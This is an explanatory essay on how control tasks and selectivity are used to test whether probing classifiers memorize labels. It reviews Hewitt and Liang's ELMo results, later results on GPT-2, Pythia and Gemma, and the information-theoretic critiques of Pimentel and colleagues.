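# Weaknesses of control tasks and selectivity as tests of probe memorization

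## What control tasks and selectivity are meant to show

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's activations hold. A language model turns each word of a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model computes a new vector from those below it. People can't interpret these vectors by reading them, so researchers start with text in which people have labeled some property, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb. They run the text through the network and train a small second model to predict the labels from the vectors. This second model is called the probe, and the vector it receives as its only input is called the representation. Training changes the probe but not the network.

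The simplest common probe is linear. It multiplies the representation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. A multilayer perceptron is more flexible because it puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the representation and the answer. Researchers score both kinds of probe on text that was not used in training. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the approach to 2015 studies of word vectors. He reports that researchers have taken a good score to mean that the representation is of high quality with respect to the property, or that the information is "readable" or "extractable", often without defining these terms.

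### Why high accuracy is ambiguous

The probe was trained on text labeled with the correct parts of speech. If it then tags 97 percent of new words correctly, the network may have worked out parts of speech on its own and stored them in the representation, or the probe may have learned much of the task from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), who introduced control tasks and selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point to the extreme case: if a representation loses nothing of the original sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In a blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to training a classifier to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera learned to recognize objects.

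One way for a probe to succeed on its own is to learn the labels word by word. Describing this requires distinguishing word types from word tokens. A word type is a distinct word form in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of that form in a text. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), an introduction by Noah Smith, illustrates the difference with the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text." It has thirteen tokens, counting the full stop, but eleven types, because "word" and lower-case "a" each occur twice.

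A probe that memorizes stores a separate label for each word type. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb", regardless of the word's role in the sentence. Testing on new sentences does not expose this, because most of their words also appeared in the training data, and "walk" will usually be a verb again.

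Tsvetkov (2022), in lecture slides for a university course, reports that giving each word its most frequent tag from the training data is 92.34 percent accurate on English *Wall Street Journal* text, while most tagging algorithms reach about 97 percent. This baseline needs only a look-up table, without a neural network. A probe with 97 percent accuracy therefore beats the table by less than five points, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the probe's score came from memorizing each word's tag.

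Hewitt's post uses a toy example to show how a probe's memorization can hide a network's failure to distinguish two classes. Linguists have sorted the words of a small language into three classes, Q, R and S. A network marks each word with one of two symbols, M or N, and its marks do not separate R from S. A probe that sees only the symbols will confuse R and S, so the researcher learns that the network does not distinguish them. But if the representation also identifies the word, as real representations commonly do, the probe can memorize which words belong to R and which to S. Its accuracy then rises, and the researcher no longer sees that the network's marks fail to separate the two classes.

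### Giving every word type a random tag

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train the same kind of probe on a control task, which it can solve only by memorizing. Their main example uses the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that annotators tagged by hand with 45 parts of speech.

1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. Hewitt and Liang draw according to how often each tag occurs among the real tokens, so that a common tag stays common, though they remark that the exact distribution is not crucial.
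2. Go through the corpus and give every token the tag of its type, whatever the context.

If *C*(*v*) is the tag drawn for type *v*, the correct answer for a token *x* is *C*(*x*). If "back" gets the tag for plural nouns, for example, it counts as a plural noun in "the back door", "back the plan" and everywhere else. The researcher trains a fresh probe on the original representations with these labels. The probe's accuracy on held-out text is the control accuracy.

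A control task must have two properties, which Hewitt and Liang call structure and randomness. Structure means that a word's type determines its label. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently, so knowing the label of "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "dog", and the probe has to store each one separately.

A control task with random labels but no structure measures very little. If each token received its own random label, nothing in the training text would carry over to the test text, and any probe would score at chance there, however much it could store. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a study of forecasting models, used random labels in place of word-type labels. Control accuracy stayed near chance at every point in the four models, and the study states that such a control does not measure what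 the probe is capable of. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs. A reader who built one from that definition could easily leave out the structure that makes the result informative.

Even a perfect memorizer falls short of 100 percent on a control task, because it can only guess the labels of test words that never occurred in the training text. The ceiling is the share of test tokens whose types occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95 of every 100 test tokens have familiar types and guesses are right one time in ten, the ceiling is 95.5 percent. The real task has no such limit, because an unfamiliar word's representation may still resemble those of nouns.

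### Selectivity, with Hewitt and Liang's figures

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, for the same kind of probe on the same representation. The idea is that a probe that does well on real tags and badly on random ones has little ability to memorize labels, so much of its success on the real tags must come from the representation.

The best-known figures come from ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first of those layers using 39,832 tagged sentences. One probe was linear, and another had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

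| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduces its error only from 2.8 to 2.7 percent on real tags, but from 28.8 to 7.2 percent on random tags. Nearly all of the extra flexibility therefore increases the probe's ability to memorize.

The ceiling affects how to interpret the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity of 4.5. Another probe in the same paper, with two hidden layers, reached 94.1 percent on the random tags, so the ceiling for this corpus cannot be much lower than that. If the one-hidden-layer probe had memorized the tags equally well, its selectivity would have been 3.2. Its actual selectivity was therefore already close to the lowest possible for a probe with its real-task accuracy.

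Hewitt and Liang concluded that researchers should interpret results from multilayer probes cautiously. The tenth of a point gained by adding a hidden layer may come from the probe's greater flexibility and be no further evidence about ELMo. In their view, a good probe is selective, meaning that it is accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the control. They did not clear the linear probe either, since it still memorized a lot, scoring 71.2 percent on random tags. Earlier researchers had likened probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on both their materials and their own skill.

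These results are from 2019, on a model the field has since moved on from, and we can infer little about a present-day transformer from the particular numbers. The method is still in use, though. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for twelve properties on two Pythia models at 19 points in their training, and used selectivity to measure how well each property can be decoded. Barez and colleagues put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing research. They also state the strong form of the inference, that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property."

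### Memorizing labels and computing the property

That strong form conflates two ways a probe can succeed without the network's help. The probe can memorize a label for each word, which is what the control task imitates, or it can learn a general rule that computes the property from other information in the representation. Such a rule is not memorization, because it extends to words outside the probe's training data, but the probe is still what computes the property. Elsewhere in their survey, Barez and colleagues themselves distinguish between a property that is *computable from* a representation and one that is *encoded in* it.

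Hewitt and Liang's own error analysis contains a likely example of a mistake that comes from a rule rather than a stored label. They examined the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The probes with a hidden layer often mistook singular proper nouns ending in *-s* for plural ones, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probes did so much less. Hewitt and Liang guess that the hidden layer lets a probe detect a sign of plurality and a sign of being a proper noun separately, and then combine them. If they are right, the probe would make the same mistake just as readily with a company name it had never seen.

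Selectivity can be high even when the probe computes the property itself. Suppose a representation consists of only two yes-or-no features, and a word has the property exactly when the two features disagree. There are ten thousand word types, spread evenly over the four possible vectors. A linear probe cannot express "the features disagree", but a probe with a hidden layer learns it easily and scores 100 percent. The control task then gives each word type one of two labels at random. About 2,500 word types share each vector, and about half of them carry each label, so no probe can do much better than 50 percent. Selectivity is therefore about 50 points, as high as this setting allows. This correctly indicates that the probe did not memorize words, but it doesn't show whether the network ever compares the two features, because the probe made that comparison itself.

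The camera is a similar case. A classifier trained on photographs recognizes objects in pictures it has not seen, which a table of stored answers could not do. Selectivity is direct evidence only about memorizing. One can defend it as indirect evidence about whether a probe can learn elaborate rules, since a probe with room to memorize thousands of arbitrary labels probably has room for such rules too. Hewitt and Liang do offer control tasks as a general guide to how expressive a kind of probe is. High control accuracy is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but low control accuracy does not rule out elaborate rules, as the two-feature example shows.

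### Four premises

Even the narrower inference from high selectivity, that the probe did not simply memorize its answers, depends on the following assumptions.

1. The representation holds nothing about the random labels, so control accuracy belongs to the probe.
2. A probe's ability to memorize random labels indicates how far it memorized the real ones.
3. The difference between the two accuracies can be compared across probes and across layers.
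4. A suitable control task exists for the property under study.

Hewitt and Liang state explicitly that, by construction, only the probe itself can learn a control task. Hewitt's post explains that a network cannot have already learned labels that were drawn at random after it was trained. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identifies this as the implicit assumption behind control tasks and tests it experimentally. Hewitt's reason is sound but incomplete. Hewitt and Liang also observe that a probe must identify the word from its vector before it can produce the right random label, and that how easy this is depends on the vector. They rely on this dependence when they compare ELMo's two layers.

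The second premise concerns what a probe *can* memorize, which may be more than it does memorize on the real task. As Wang and colleagues describe it, selectivity subtracts the part of a probe's score that it can get by storing one label per input type. Storing labels is the only way to score above chance on the control task, but the real task allows other ways, so a probe that can store 92.8 percent of the labels may not have needed to. Read literally, the subtraction would attribute 92.8 of the hidden-layer probe's 97.3 points to memorization, which nobody has shown.

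Selectivity is mainly used for comparison, since a single score such as 26.0 is rarely useful on its own. Hewitt and Liang use it to compare kinds of probes and to compare layers. Wang and colleagues track it throughout a model's training to find when it rises fastest. These comparisons all treat a point of selectivity as the same quantity across probes, layers and stages of training.

Part-of-speech tagging suits the fourth premise unusually well because a word's tag depends largely on its type. Belinkov notes that control tasks fit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Even for dependency edges, the links between a word and the word it attaches to, Hewitt and Liang had to use random attachment rules instead of random tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes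 a model's states along a chain of reasoning steps, assigns the random labels by position in the chain because that is the feature a probe could exploit. A probe can then do well on the control only by recovering a state's position, so the score corrects for reliance on position rather than memorization of words.

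## Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe

The random labels do come from outside the network, but the rest of the first premise, that control accuracy is due entirely to the probe, doesn't follow from this.

As Hewitt and Liang themselves observe, a probe has to identify a word to give its label. The probe must learn the labels from its training text, and a larger probe can memorize more of them. But it can give the right label only if the word's vector, which comes from the network, distinguishes that word from others. If two words have identical vectors, no probe can give them different labels, however large it is. A linear probe identifies the word and labels it in a single calculation, but it can still fail either because it hasn't learned the label or because the vector doesn't distinguish the word.

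### Four words and one probe

Suppose a text contains only the words "cat", "dog", "run" and "sing", all equally common. "Cat" and "dog" are always nouns, and "run" and "sing" are always verbs. The control task randomly labels "cat" and "run" as nouns and "dog" and "sing" as verbs, so one real noun and one real verb get each label. The probe is linear and takes a vector of four numbers.

One network represents each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that word's own position and 0 everywhere else. "Cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The probe has a separate weight for every combination of position and label, so it can learn any label for any word. It scores 100 percent on both the real tags and the random ones, so selectivity is 0.

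In another network, the vector marks only the part of speech. Both nouns are (1, 0, 0, 0) and both verbs are (0, 1, 0, 0). The probe again scores 100 percent on the real tags. On the random tags, it has to give "cat" and "dog" the same answer, which is right for only one of them. The same happens with the two verbs, so the probe scores 50 percent and selectivity is 50.

The probe has the same form and the same number of weights in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the vectors. In general, if *P*(*h*) is the share of tokens with vector *h*, and *P*(*y* | *h*) is the share of those tokens with random label *y*, the highest control accuracy any probe can reach is

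Σ*ₕ* *P*(*h*) · max*ᵧ* *P*(*y* | *h*).

The probe's best strategy is to give each group of tokens that share a vector the group's most common label. Its highest possible accuracy is then 1 for the one-hot vectors and ½ for the vectors that mark only the part of speech.

In a real language model, context makes nearly every token's vector slightly different, so identical vectors are rare. Control accuracy then depends on how easily a particular kind of probe can separate the words. A linear probe can assign arbitrary labels to as many words as the vectors have dimensions, provided that the words' vectors are linearly independent. The Penn Treebank has far more word types than an ELMo vector has dimensions, so a linear probe's success on the random tags depends on how the network has arranged the words' vectors.

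A third network's vector could have six numbers, four that identify the word and two that mark the part of speech as clearly as the second network did. But the probe can now label each word separately, so it scores 100 percent on both tasks and selectivity drops from 50 to 0. The probe may have used the part-of-speech numbers or memorized the words, and we can't tell which from the score. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a representation lacks the property.

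### Word identity in ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang compared three representations using the same kinds of probe. Two were ELMo's recurrent layers. The third was an untrained baseline, for which they took ELMo's trained word vectors, which don't depend on context, and ran them through a recurrent network with random weights. They published accuracy on the real tags and selectivity, and subtracting one from the other gives the control accuracy. These are the results for the linear probe:

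| Representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Control accuracy varies by more than ten points even though the probe is always linear. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to how easily a probe can identify a word from its representation. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors than layer 2, so word identity is easier to recover from it, and a probe can use that identity to help predict the part of speech. On their account, layer 1's slightly higher accuracy on real tags may come from word identity rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

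Hewitt and Liang use the same idea to defend layer 2 against the untrained baseline. Probes are almost equally accurate on the two, which might suggest that layer 2 contains nothing about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors supply. But probes can exploit word identity less on layer 2, so Hewitt and Liang infer that they must be using something the network learned. The inference is reasonable, but they overstate it when they say that probes on layer 2 are "unable" to rely on word identity as probes on the baseline do. The linear probe still gets 65.2 percent of the random tags right on layer 2, which it could not do without identifying a great many words.

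Layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective than layer 1, but its accuracy on the real tags is 0.6 points lower. Its selectivity is higher only because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower. A layer can thus be more selective because words are harder to identify from it, even if the property is no easier to predict.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the part-of-speech test with a larger probe (two hidden layers of 1,000 units) and added ELMo's layer 0, the word vectors. On layer 0, the probe scored 93.7 percent on the real tags and 96.3 percent on the random ones, so selectivity was −2.6. On layers 1 and 2, control accuracy fell to 91.9 and 89.4 percent, while accuracy on the real tags rose to 97.5 and 97.3 percent.

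Layer 0 is close to the one-hot network in the example. Every token of "back" has the same vector and the same random tag, so the probe can learn to map one to the other. The real tag of "back" depends on the sentence, but the vector contains no information about the sentence, so the probe can't tell which tag is correct. The random task is therefore easier on this layer, and a negative selectivity score is not evidence of a problem with the probe.

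### Twenty newer models

The same pattern appears in models much larger and more recent than ELMo. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes throughout 25 language models to predict a word's inflection (a grammatical form such as plural or past tense) and its base form (such as "walk" for "walked"). Their linear probe suits comparisons between layers because a formula gives its weights directly, with no training schedule that could vary between layers.

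In Pythia-6.9B, the linear probe's accuracy on inflection barely changed, from 94.2 percent at the first layer to 95.3 percent at the last. Control accuracy, again calculated by subtraction, fell from 92.5 to 46.9 percent, so selectivity rose from 1.7 to 48.4. In the much smaller BERT-Base, control accuracy fell from 58.6 to 34.2 percent. Control accuracy was lower at the last layer than at the first in all twenty models for which Li and Subramani list English results.

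If word identity explains the fall in control accuracy, that accuracy should rise again wherever words become easier to identify. Google's Gemma-2-2B is a test case because the linear probe's accuracy at predicting base forms drops halfway through the model and then partly recovers.

| Depth in Gemma-2-2B | Base form (%) | Random labels (%) | Inflection (%) | Selectivity for inflection (points) |
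|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 94.4 | 80.5 | 93.6 | 13.1 |
| One quarter | 81.7 | 50.8 | 97.4 | 46.6 |
| Halfway | 69.4 | 39.8 | 96.3 | 56.5 |
| Three quarters | 79.2 | 50.8 | 97.2 | 46.4 |
| Last layer | 72.8 | 43.6 | 94.8 | 51.2 |

Control accuracy falls, rises and falls again across the layers, as does accuracy on base forms. Selectivity peaks halfway through the model, where inflection is slightly harder to predict than at the layers on either side. But in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on base forms rises from 91.6 to 95.2 percent over the first quarter of the layers while control accuracy falls from 85.6 to 59.4 percent. Part of the reason may be that "walk" and "walked" share a base form but have separate random labels, so a layer can make the base form easy to predict while making the exact word harder to identify.

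The results for base forms also include a real case that resembles the third toy network. At Pythia's first layer, the linear probe identifies 98.0 percent of base forms, with a selectivity of −0.2. A layer that represents word identity very clearly should give near-zero selectivity, because a probe can use it to score high on both base forms and random labels. Li and Subramani instead take near-zero selectivity on this task to mean that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations.

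Vector length also complicates comparisons between models. A linear probe has one weight per label for each number in the vector, so a longer vector gives it more weights. Pythia-6.9B's vectors are several times as long as BERT-Base's, which may explain some of the gap between 92.5 and 58.6 percent control accuracy at their first layers. Vector length can't explain the falls in control accuracy across the layers of a single model, because the vectors have the same length at every layer.

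### Three methods on GPT-2

*Probing via Prompting* tests the premise more directly. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should be the same for any representation. The paper therefore uses three methods to compare the ordinary GPT-2 small with a copy whose parameters have been reset to random values.

Logistic regression, a linear probe, takes GPT-2's last layer as input. A multilayer perceptron with 512 hidden units takes a weighted mixture of all twelve layers and learns the mixture weights during training. The third method uses GPT-2 itself instead of a separate probe. GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by the target word, such as "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand" and then "brand", and its prediction of the next symbol gives the part of speech. Training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, which influences the computation in every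 layer, and leaves GPT-2's own weights fixed.

| Method | GPT-2 | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Logistic regression | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Prompting | Reset | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Reset | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
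| Logistic regression | Reset | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, which would make it the method most prone to memorizing. Results on the reset model suggest the opposite, because prompting learns the least there. Its accuracy on the real tags is 13.14 percent, barely above the 12.58 percent that comes from always guessing the most common tag. The other two methods learn a good deal from the training labels even though the reset network has learned nothing.

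The paper resolves the contradiction by concluding that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on how expressive the probe is, because control accuracy falls for every method when the model is reset. The drop is 67 points for prompting, 24 for the multilayer perceptron and 13 for logistic regression.

That conclusion is right, but the three falls don't support it equally well. The two ordinary probes are better evidence because each reads the model in the same way before and after the reset. Prompting relies on GPT-2 itself to do the task, with the prefix steering it, so a reset removes much of the machinery that does the labeling as well as changing the vectors. A near-total collapse is therefore unsurprising. Prompting also has the highest selectivity of the three on the reset model, but this means very little. Always guessing the most common label would score 12.58 percent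 on the real tags and 6.58 percent on the random ones, a difference of 6.00 points without learning anything from the words.

The ranking on the trained model is also less informative than it seems, because the three methods use different representations. Logistic regression uses only the last layer, where word identity is comparatively hard to recover. In Li and Subramani's results for the small GPT-2, a linear probe's control accuracy falls from 59.2 percent at the first layer to 36.2 percent at the last. Some of logistic regression's high selectivity may therefore come from the choice of layer. Prompting repeats the target word just before the model answers, which probably raises control accuracy by making the word easier to identify.

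### Why the two untrained baselines disagree

In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained baseline had higher control accuracy than the trained layers, whereas the reset GPT-2 had lower control accuracy than the trained model. The obvious difference is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the network above them, while the reset GPT-2 has no trained word vectors. Hewitt and Liang's baseline starts with vectors that already distinguish words well, and its random layer has never learned to replace a word's identity with information more useful for prediction.

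This can't be the whole explanation, because random word vectors can identify words too. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested recurrent networks in which everything was random, including the word vectors. Trained on all the available labeled data, a probe on the random word vectors tagged about 90 percent of words correctly, the same as a table of each word's most frequent tag. The random vectors contained no information about grammar, so the probe must have learned to recognize them one by one. They also trained probes to identify a nearby word from the current word's vector, and probes on untrained networks did better than those on every trained network they tried.

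Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that the amount of probe training data also matters. When they cut it to 1 percent, accuracy on the random word vectors fell to about 79 percent, below the 81.8 percent that the look-up table reached with the same data. Accuracy on the first random layer fell much further, from about 94 to 74.5 percent, while accuracy on their best trained language model fell only about two points. A probe can evidently recover words from random vectors, but it needs many examples, and random layers on top make it harder.

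The GPT-2 probes made a single pass through their training data, and the reset model had twelve random layers. Hewitt and Liang allowed up to about forty passes, and their baseline put one random network on top of trained word vectors. These differences would all move control accuracy in the same direction, and neither experiment separates their effects. Restoring the reset GPT-2's trained word vectors, or training its probes for longer, could separate them. The premise still fails despite the disagreement, because each experiment changes control accuracy by changing the network. But the disagreement does show that calling a baseline "untrained" is too vague to predict whether the score will rise or fall.

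### What survives if the score is joint

Hewitt and Liang have a good reply to much of this. They compare probes to craftspeople, with performance depending on both the probe and its materials, and they describe control tasks as measuring how well a probe can decode a random function "from the representation of interest". On this reading, control accuracy measures how well a particular kind of probe can attach arbitrary labels to words when it reads particular vectors. The statement that only the probe can learn a control task then means that the list of labels is not in the network, which is true.

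Although control accuracy depends on both the probe and the representation, high selectivity still supports the inference that the probe didn't memorize the real tags, at least as far as the first premise is concerned. Suppose that a probe scores 97 percent on real tags and 50 percent on random ones. It may have done poorly on the random tags because it can't store a long list or because the vectors don't identify the words well. Either limitation would also have made the real tags harder to memorize, so a researcher who only wants to rule out memorization doesn't need to know which one was responsible.

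Comparing two kinds of probe also remains valid if both read the same vectors. The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer both read ELMo's first layer, so the gap between 71.2 and 92.8 percent on random tags does reflect a difference between the probes. But the size of that gap depends on the representation. On the toy vectors that mark only the part of speech, both probes would score 50 percent on random tags, and the more flexible one would seem no better at memorizing. A researcher who finds a probe selective on one model has to run the control task again before relying on that probe for another model.

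This dependence causes the most trouble when comparing layers. When the probe is the same, a difference in control accuracy shows how readily it can use word identity at each layer, which is useful to know if two layers have similar accuracy on the real task. But a difference in selectivity doesn't show which layer represents the property better, since a layer can have higher selectivity just because the probe has more trouble using word identity there.

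The same problem affects studies that track selectivity through a model's training, as Wang and colleagues do. Li and Subramani probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at successive training checkpoints. Accuracy on inflection was high from the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly afterward, while selectivity rose rapidly over the first few. Someone who saw only the selectivity curve could easily conclude that the models were still learning inflection during that period, but most of the rise came from the probe getting worse at fitting random labels.

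## Whether memorizing random labels resembles memorizing the real ones

This problem did not affect Wang and colleagues' results, because the control scores in their models barely changed during training. For part-of-speech tagging and several other tasks, their selectivity curve has almost the same shape as the accuracy curve. But subtracting even a steady control score is useful only if the second premise is true, that the probe's ability to memorize random labels indicates how much it memorized the real ones.

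Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made the main criticism of this premise in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a year after control tasks appeared. They agree that probing needs baselines but object to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. They propose a baseline that removes information from the representation instead of randomizing the labels.

### A control without ambiguity

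In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same random tag everywhere. Pimentel and colleagues object that this removes the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult and leaves a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language.

Counts of ambiguous words seem to support them. *MBT*, a paper on an early tagger, draws on a sample of *Wall Street Journal* text with 57,962 word types. Only 13 percent of the types occur with more than one tag, but they account for 76 percent of the tokens. Most of those tokens carry their word's usual tag, though, which is why the look-up table of usual tags reaches 92.34 percent on such text. For example, "once" appears 330 times as an adverb and 77 times as a preposition or conjunction, so always answering "adverb" is right 81 percent of the time.

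Pimentel and colleagues' own figures weaken their objection. They estimate that the uncertainty about an English word's part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits with no information about the word. Knowing only the word type reduces it to 0.64 bits, and a vector from the language model BERT reduces it to 0.23. They conclude that words are not very ambiguous in part of speech, so in part-of-speech tagging the control differs from real language less than their objection suggests.

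Hewitt and Liang also have a reason to leave out ambiguity, because if a word's label changed with the context, a probe could no longer do well just by memorizing words.

The objection does reveal a problem with subtracting control accuracy, however. A word with one fixed label is easier to memorize than a word with two, so control accuracy overstates how well a probe could do on the real task by memorizing. The error is small for parts of speech and large for properties that depend on the sentence. Wang and colleagues probed for a word's distance from the word it attaches to and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Selectivity was negative on both. They explain that a linear probe can easily read word identity from the vectors, while these two properties depend more on context. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the models' vectors did become more informative, even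 though the subtraction removed more than memorizing words could have contributed.

### The look-up table

Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the best solution to a control task has no learned parameters. It gives each test word the label that word had in the training text, or the most common label in the training text if the word did not occur there.

The accuracy of this table is easy to derive. Let *u* be the share of test tokens whose word type never occurred in training, and let *e* be the share of test tokens that do not have the commonest label. The table is right on all the familiar tokens, which are a share 1 − *u* of the total. On the unfamiliar ones it is right only when the label happens to be the commonest, a share 1 − *e* of them. Its accuracy is therefore

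(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *ue*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3 percent of test tokens are unfamiliar and 87 percent do not have the most common label. The table then scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4 percent. The formula assumes that unfamiliar words have the most common label as often as other words do. This is only roughly true, because one very frequent word can make its random label the most common. The error hardly matters when so few tokens are unfamiliar. If 90 percent of the unfamiliar tokens did not have the most common label, the score would be 97.3 percent.

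Hewitt and Liang had already described nearly the same ceiling, so the two sides disagree only on whether it's a defect. If a task is supposed to isolate memorization, a memorizer ought to be the best at it. The phrase "no learned parameters" makes the table sound simpler than it is. The table has no fitted weights, but it holds an entry for every word in the training text. It also receives the word itself, whereas a probe must recover it from a vector.

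The table scores about 92.3 percent on the real tags and, with the illustrative values, 97.4 percent on the random ones, which gives a selectivity of about −5. So on part-of-speech tagging a pure memorizer has negative selectivity, and a selectivity near zero does not show that a probe only memorized. The probe with one hidden layer on ELMo has a selectivity of 4.5, which looks poor but is nearly ten points higher than the table's.

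Real tags, unlike random labels, follow patterns such as word endings and word order that carry over to new words. A statistical tagger described in *TnT* correctly tagged 97.7 percent of familiar words in German newspaper text and 89.0 percent of unfamiliar ones. In the example above, the table's accuracy on unfamiliar words with random labels would be 13 percent.

### Why memorization should count against a probe

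People who know a language have memorized much of it, starting with its words. Pimentel and colleagues therefore question penalizing probes for memorizing, and they argue that choosing probes for high selectivity amounts to choosing probes that are bad at memorizing.

The obvious reply is that a probe should be penalized only for facts it stores itself. When a probe stores the fact that "cat" is a noun, it got that fact from the people who labeled the text, so this gives no information about the network. If the network had recorded the fact in the vector, the probe could have read it there. But selectivity can also penalize a probe when the network did record the fact. The toy network whose vectors contained both the word's identity and its part of speech had a selectivity of 0, even though it recorded parts of speech perfectly.

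Pimentel and colleagues have a deeper reason for their position, which is that they reject the choice between "the representation encodes the property" and "the probe learned the task". They define probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the tag. If *T* is the tag and *R* the representation, a probe's average loss (its cross-entropy, in bits) is

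loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + *K*.

Here *H*(*T*) is the initial uncertainty, *I*(*T*; *R*) is the mutual information, and *K* is the probe's shortfall from an ideal predictor, which is never negative. No probe can extract more information than the vector contains, so a lower loss always gives a closer estimate of *I*(*T*; *R*). On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

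Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equation to defend the choice. The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because *K* is small, and they take a small *K* to mean that the probe has learned the task. But a small *K* is not evidence of memorizing, because a probe that follows a general rule also has a small *K*. More seriously, they assume in their account of control tasks that the random labels are independent of the representation. If that were true of labels given to word types, no probe could beat chance on them, yet the linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 71.2 percent.

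Pimentel and colleagues themselves give the best argument against always using the strongest probe. BERT practically never gives two sentences the same vectors, so a perfect probe could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe would teach us about the language and nothing about BERT.

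Some of the same researchers soon returned to memorization in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020). They measured a probe's complexity by shuffling the labels and seeing how many the probe could fit in its own training set. They plot this against accuracy on the real task instead of subtracting one from the other. They also show that simplicity alone is a bad criterion. When they allowed only very simple probes, one-hot vectors, which contain only the word's identity, looked better than BERT's. That result makes it hard to treat memorization as irrelevant, but it doesn't support subtracting it either.

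### The company names

Hewitt and Liang's error analysis is the other point of dispute. Their hidden-layer probes tend to tag company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They suggest this may be an example of an unselective probe reflecting the network less faithfully, because the probe may combine signals that the network kept apart.

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the more complex probe misleads the researcher less often because it makes slightly fewer mistakes overall, with 97.3 percent accuracy compared to 97.2 percent, and that the way to fix the remaining mistakes is to use a better probe.

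Hewitt and Liang found that the hidden layer helped most in telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the annotators had tagged "rental" as an adjective. Annotators tagged such phrases inconsistently. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* lists chains of nouns that could also be adjectives among the structures with incoherent tags in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Some of the hidden layer's advantage of a tenth of a point may therefore come from fitting the annotators' habits.

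The two sides mean different things by "a misleading probe". Accuracy measures agreement with the annotators, while Hewitt and Liang care about agreement with the network, and a probe can agree more with the annotators while agreeing less with the network. Hewitt and Liang are right to distinguish the two, but their explanation of the company names is still a guess. Testing it would take an experiment on the network, such as altering the signal for plurals in the vector and observing how the network's predictions change. Even a positive result would provide little evidence about the second premise, because a probe that misapplies a rule about plurals is not memorizing.

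Pimentel and colleagues make a similar argument about ELMo's second layer. A probe with a hidden layer scores 97.0 percent on that layer and 97.1 percent on the untrained baseline, while a linear probe does slightly better on ELMo. They say that a more complex probe is needed to separate the two, and that the linear probe's result shows only that ELMo makes the information more accessible. But many researchers want to measure accessibility, and Pimentel and colleagues themselves urge the field to define "ease of extraction" properly. A stronger probe also seems unlikely to help, because by their own reasoning, stronger probes should bring the scores of any two representations that preserve the sentence closer together.

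### What a probe can memorize and what it did memorize

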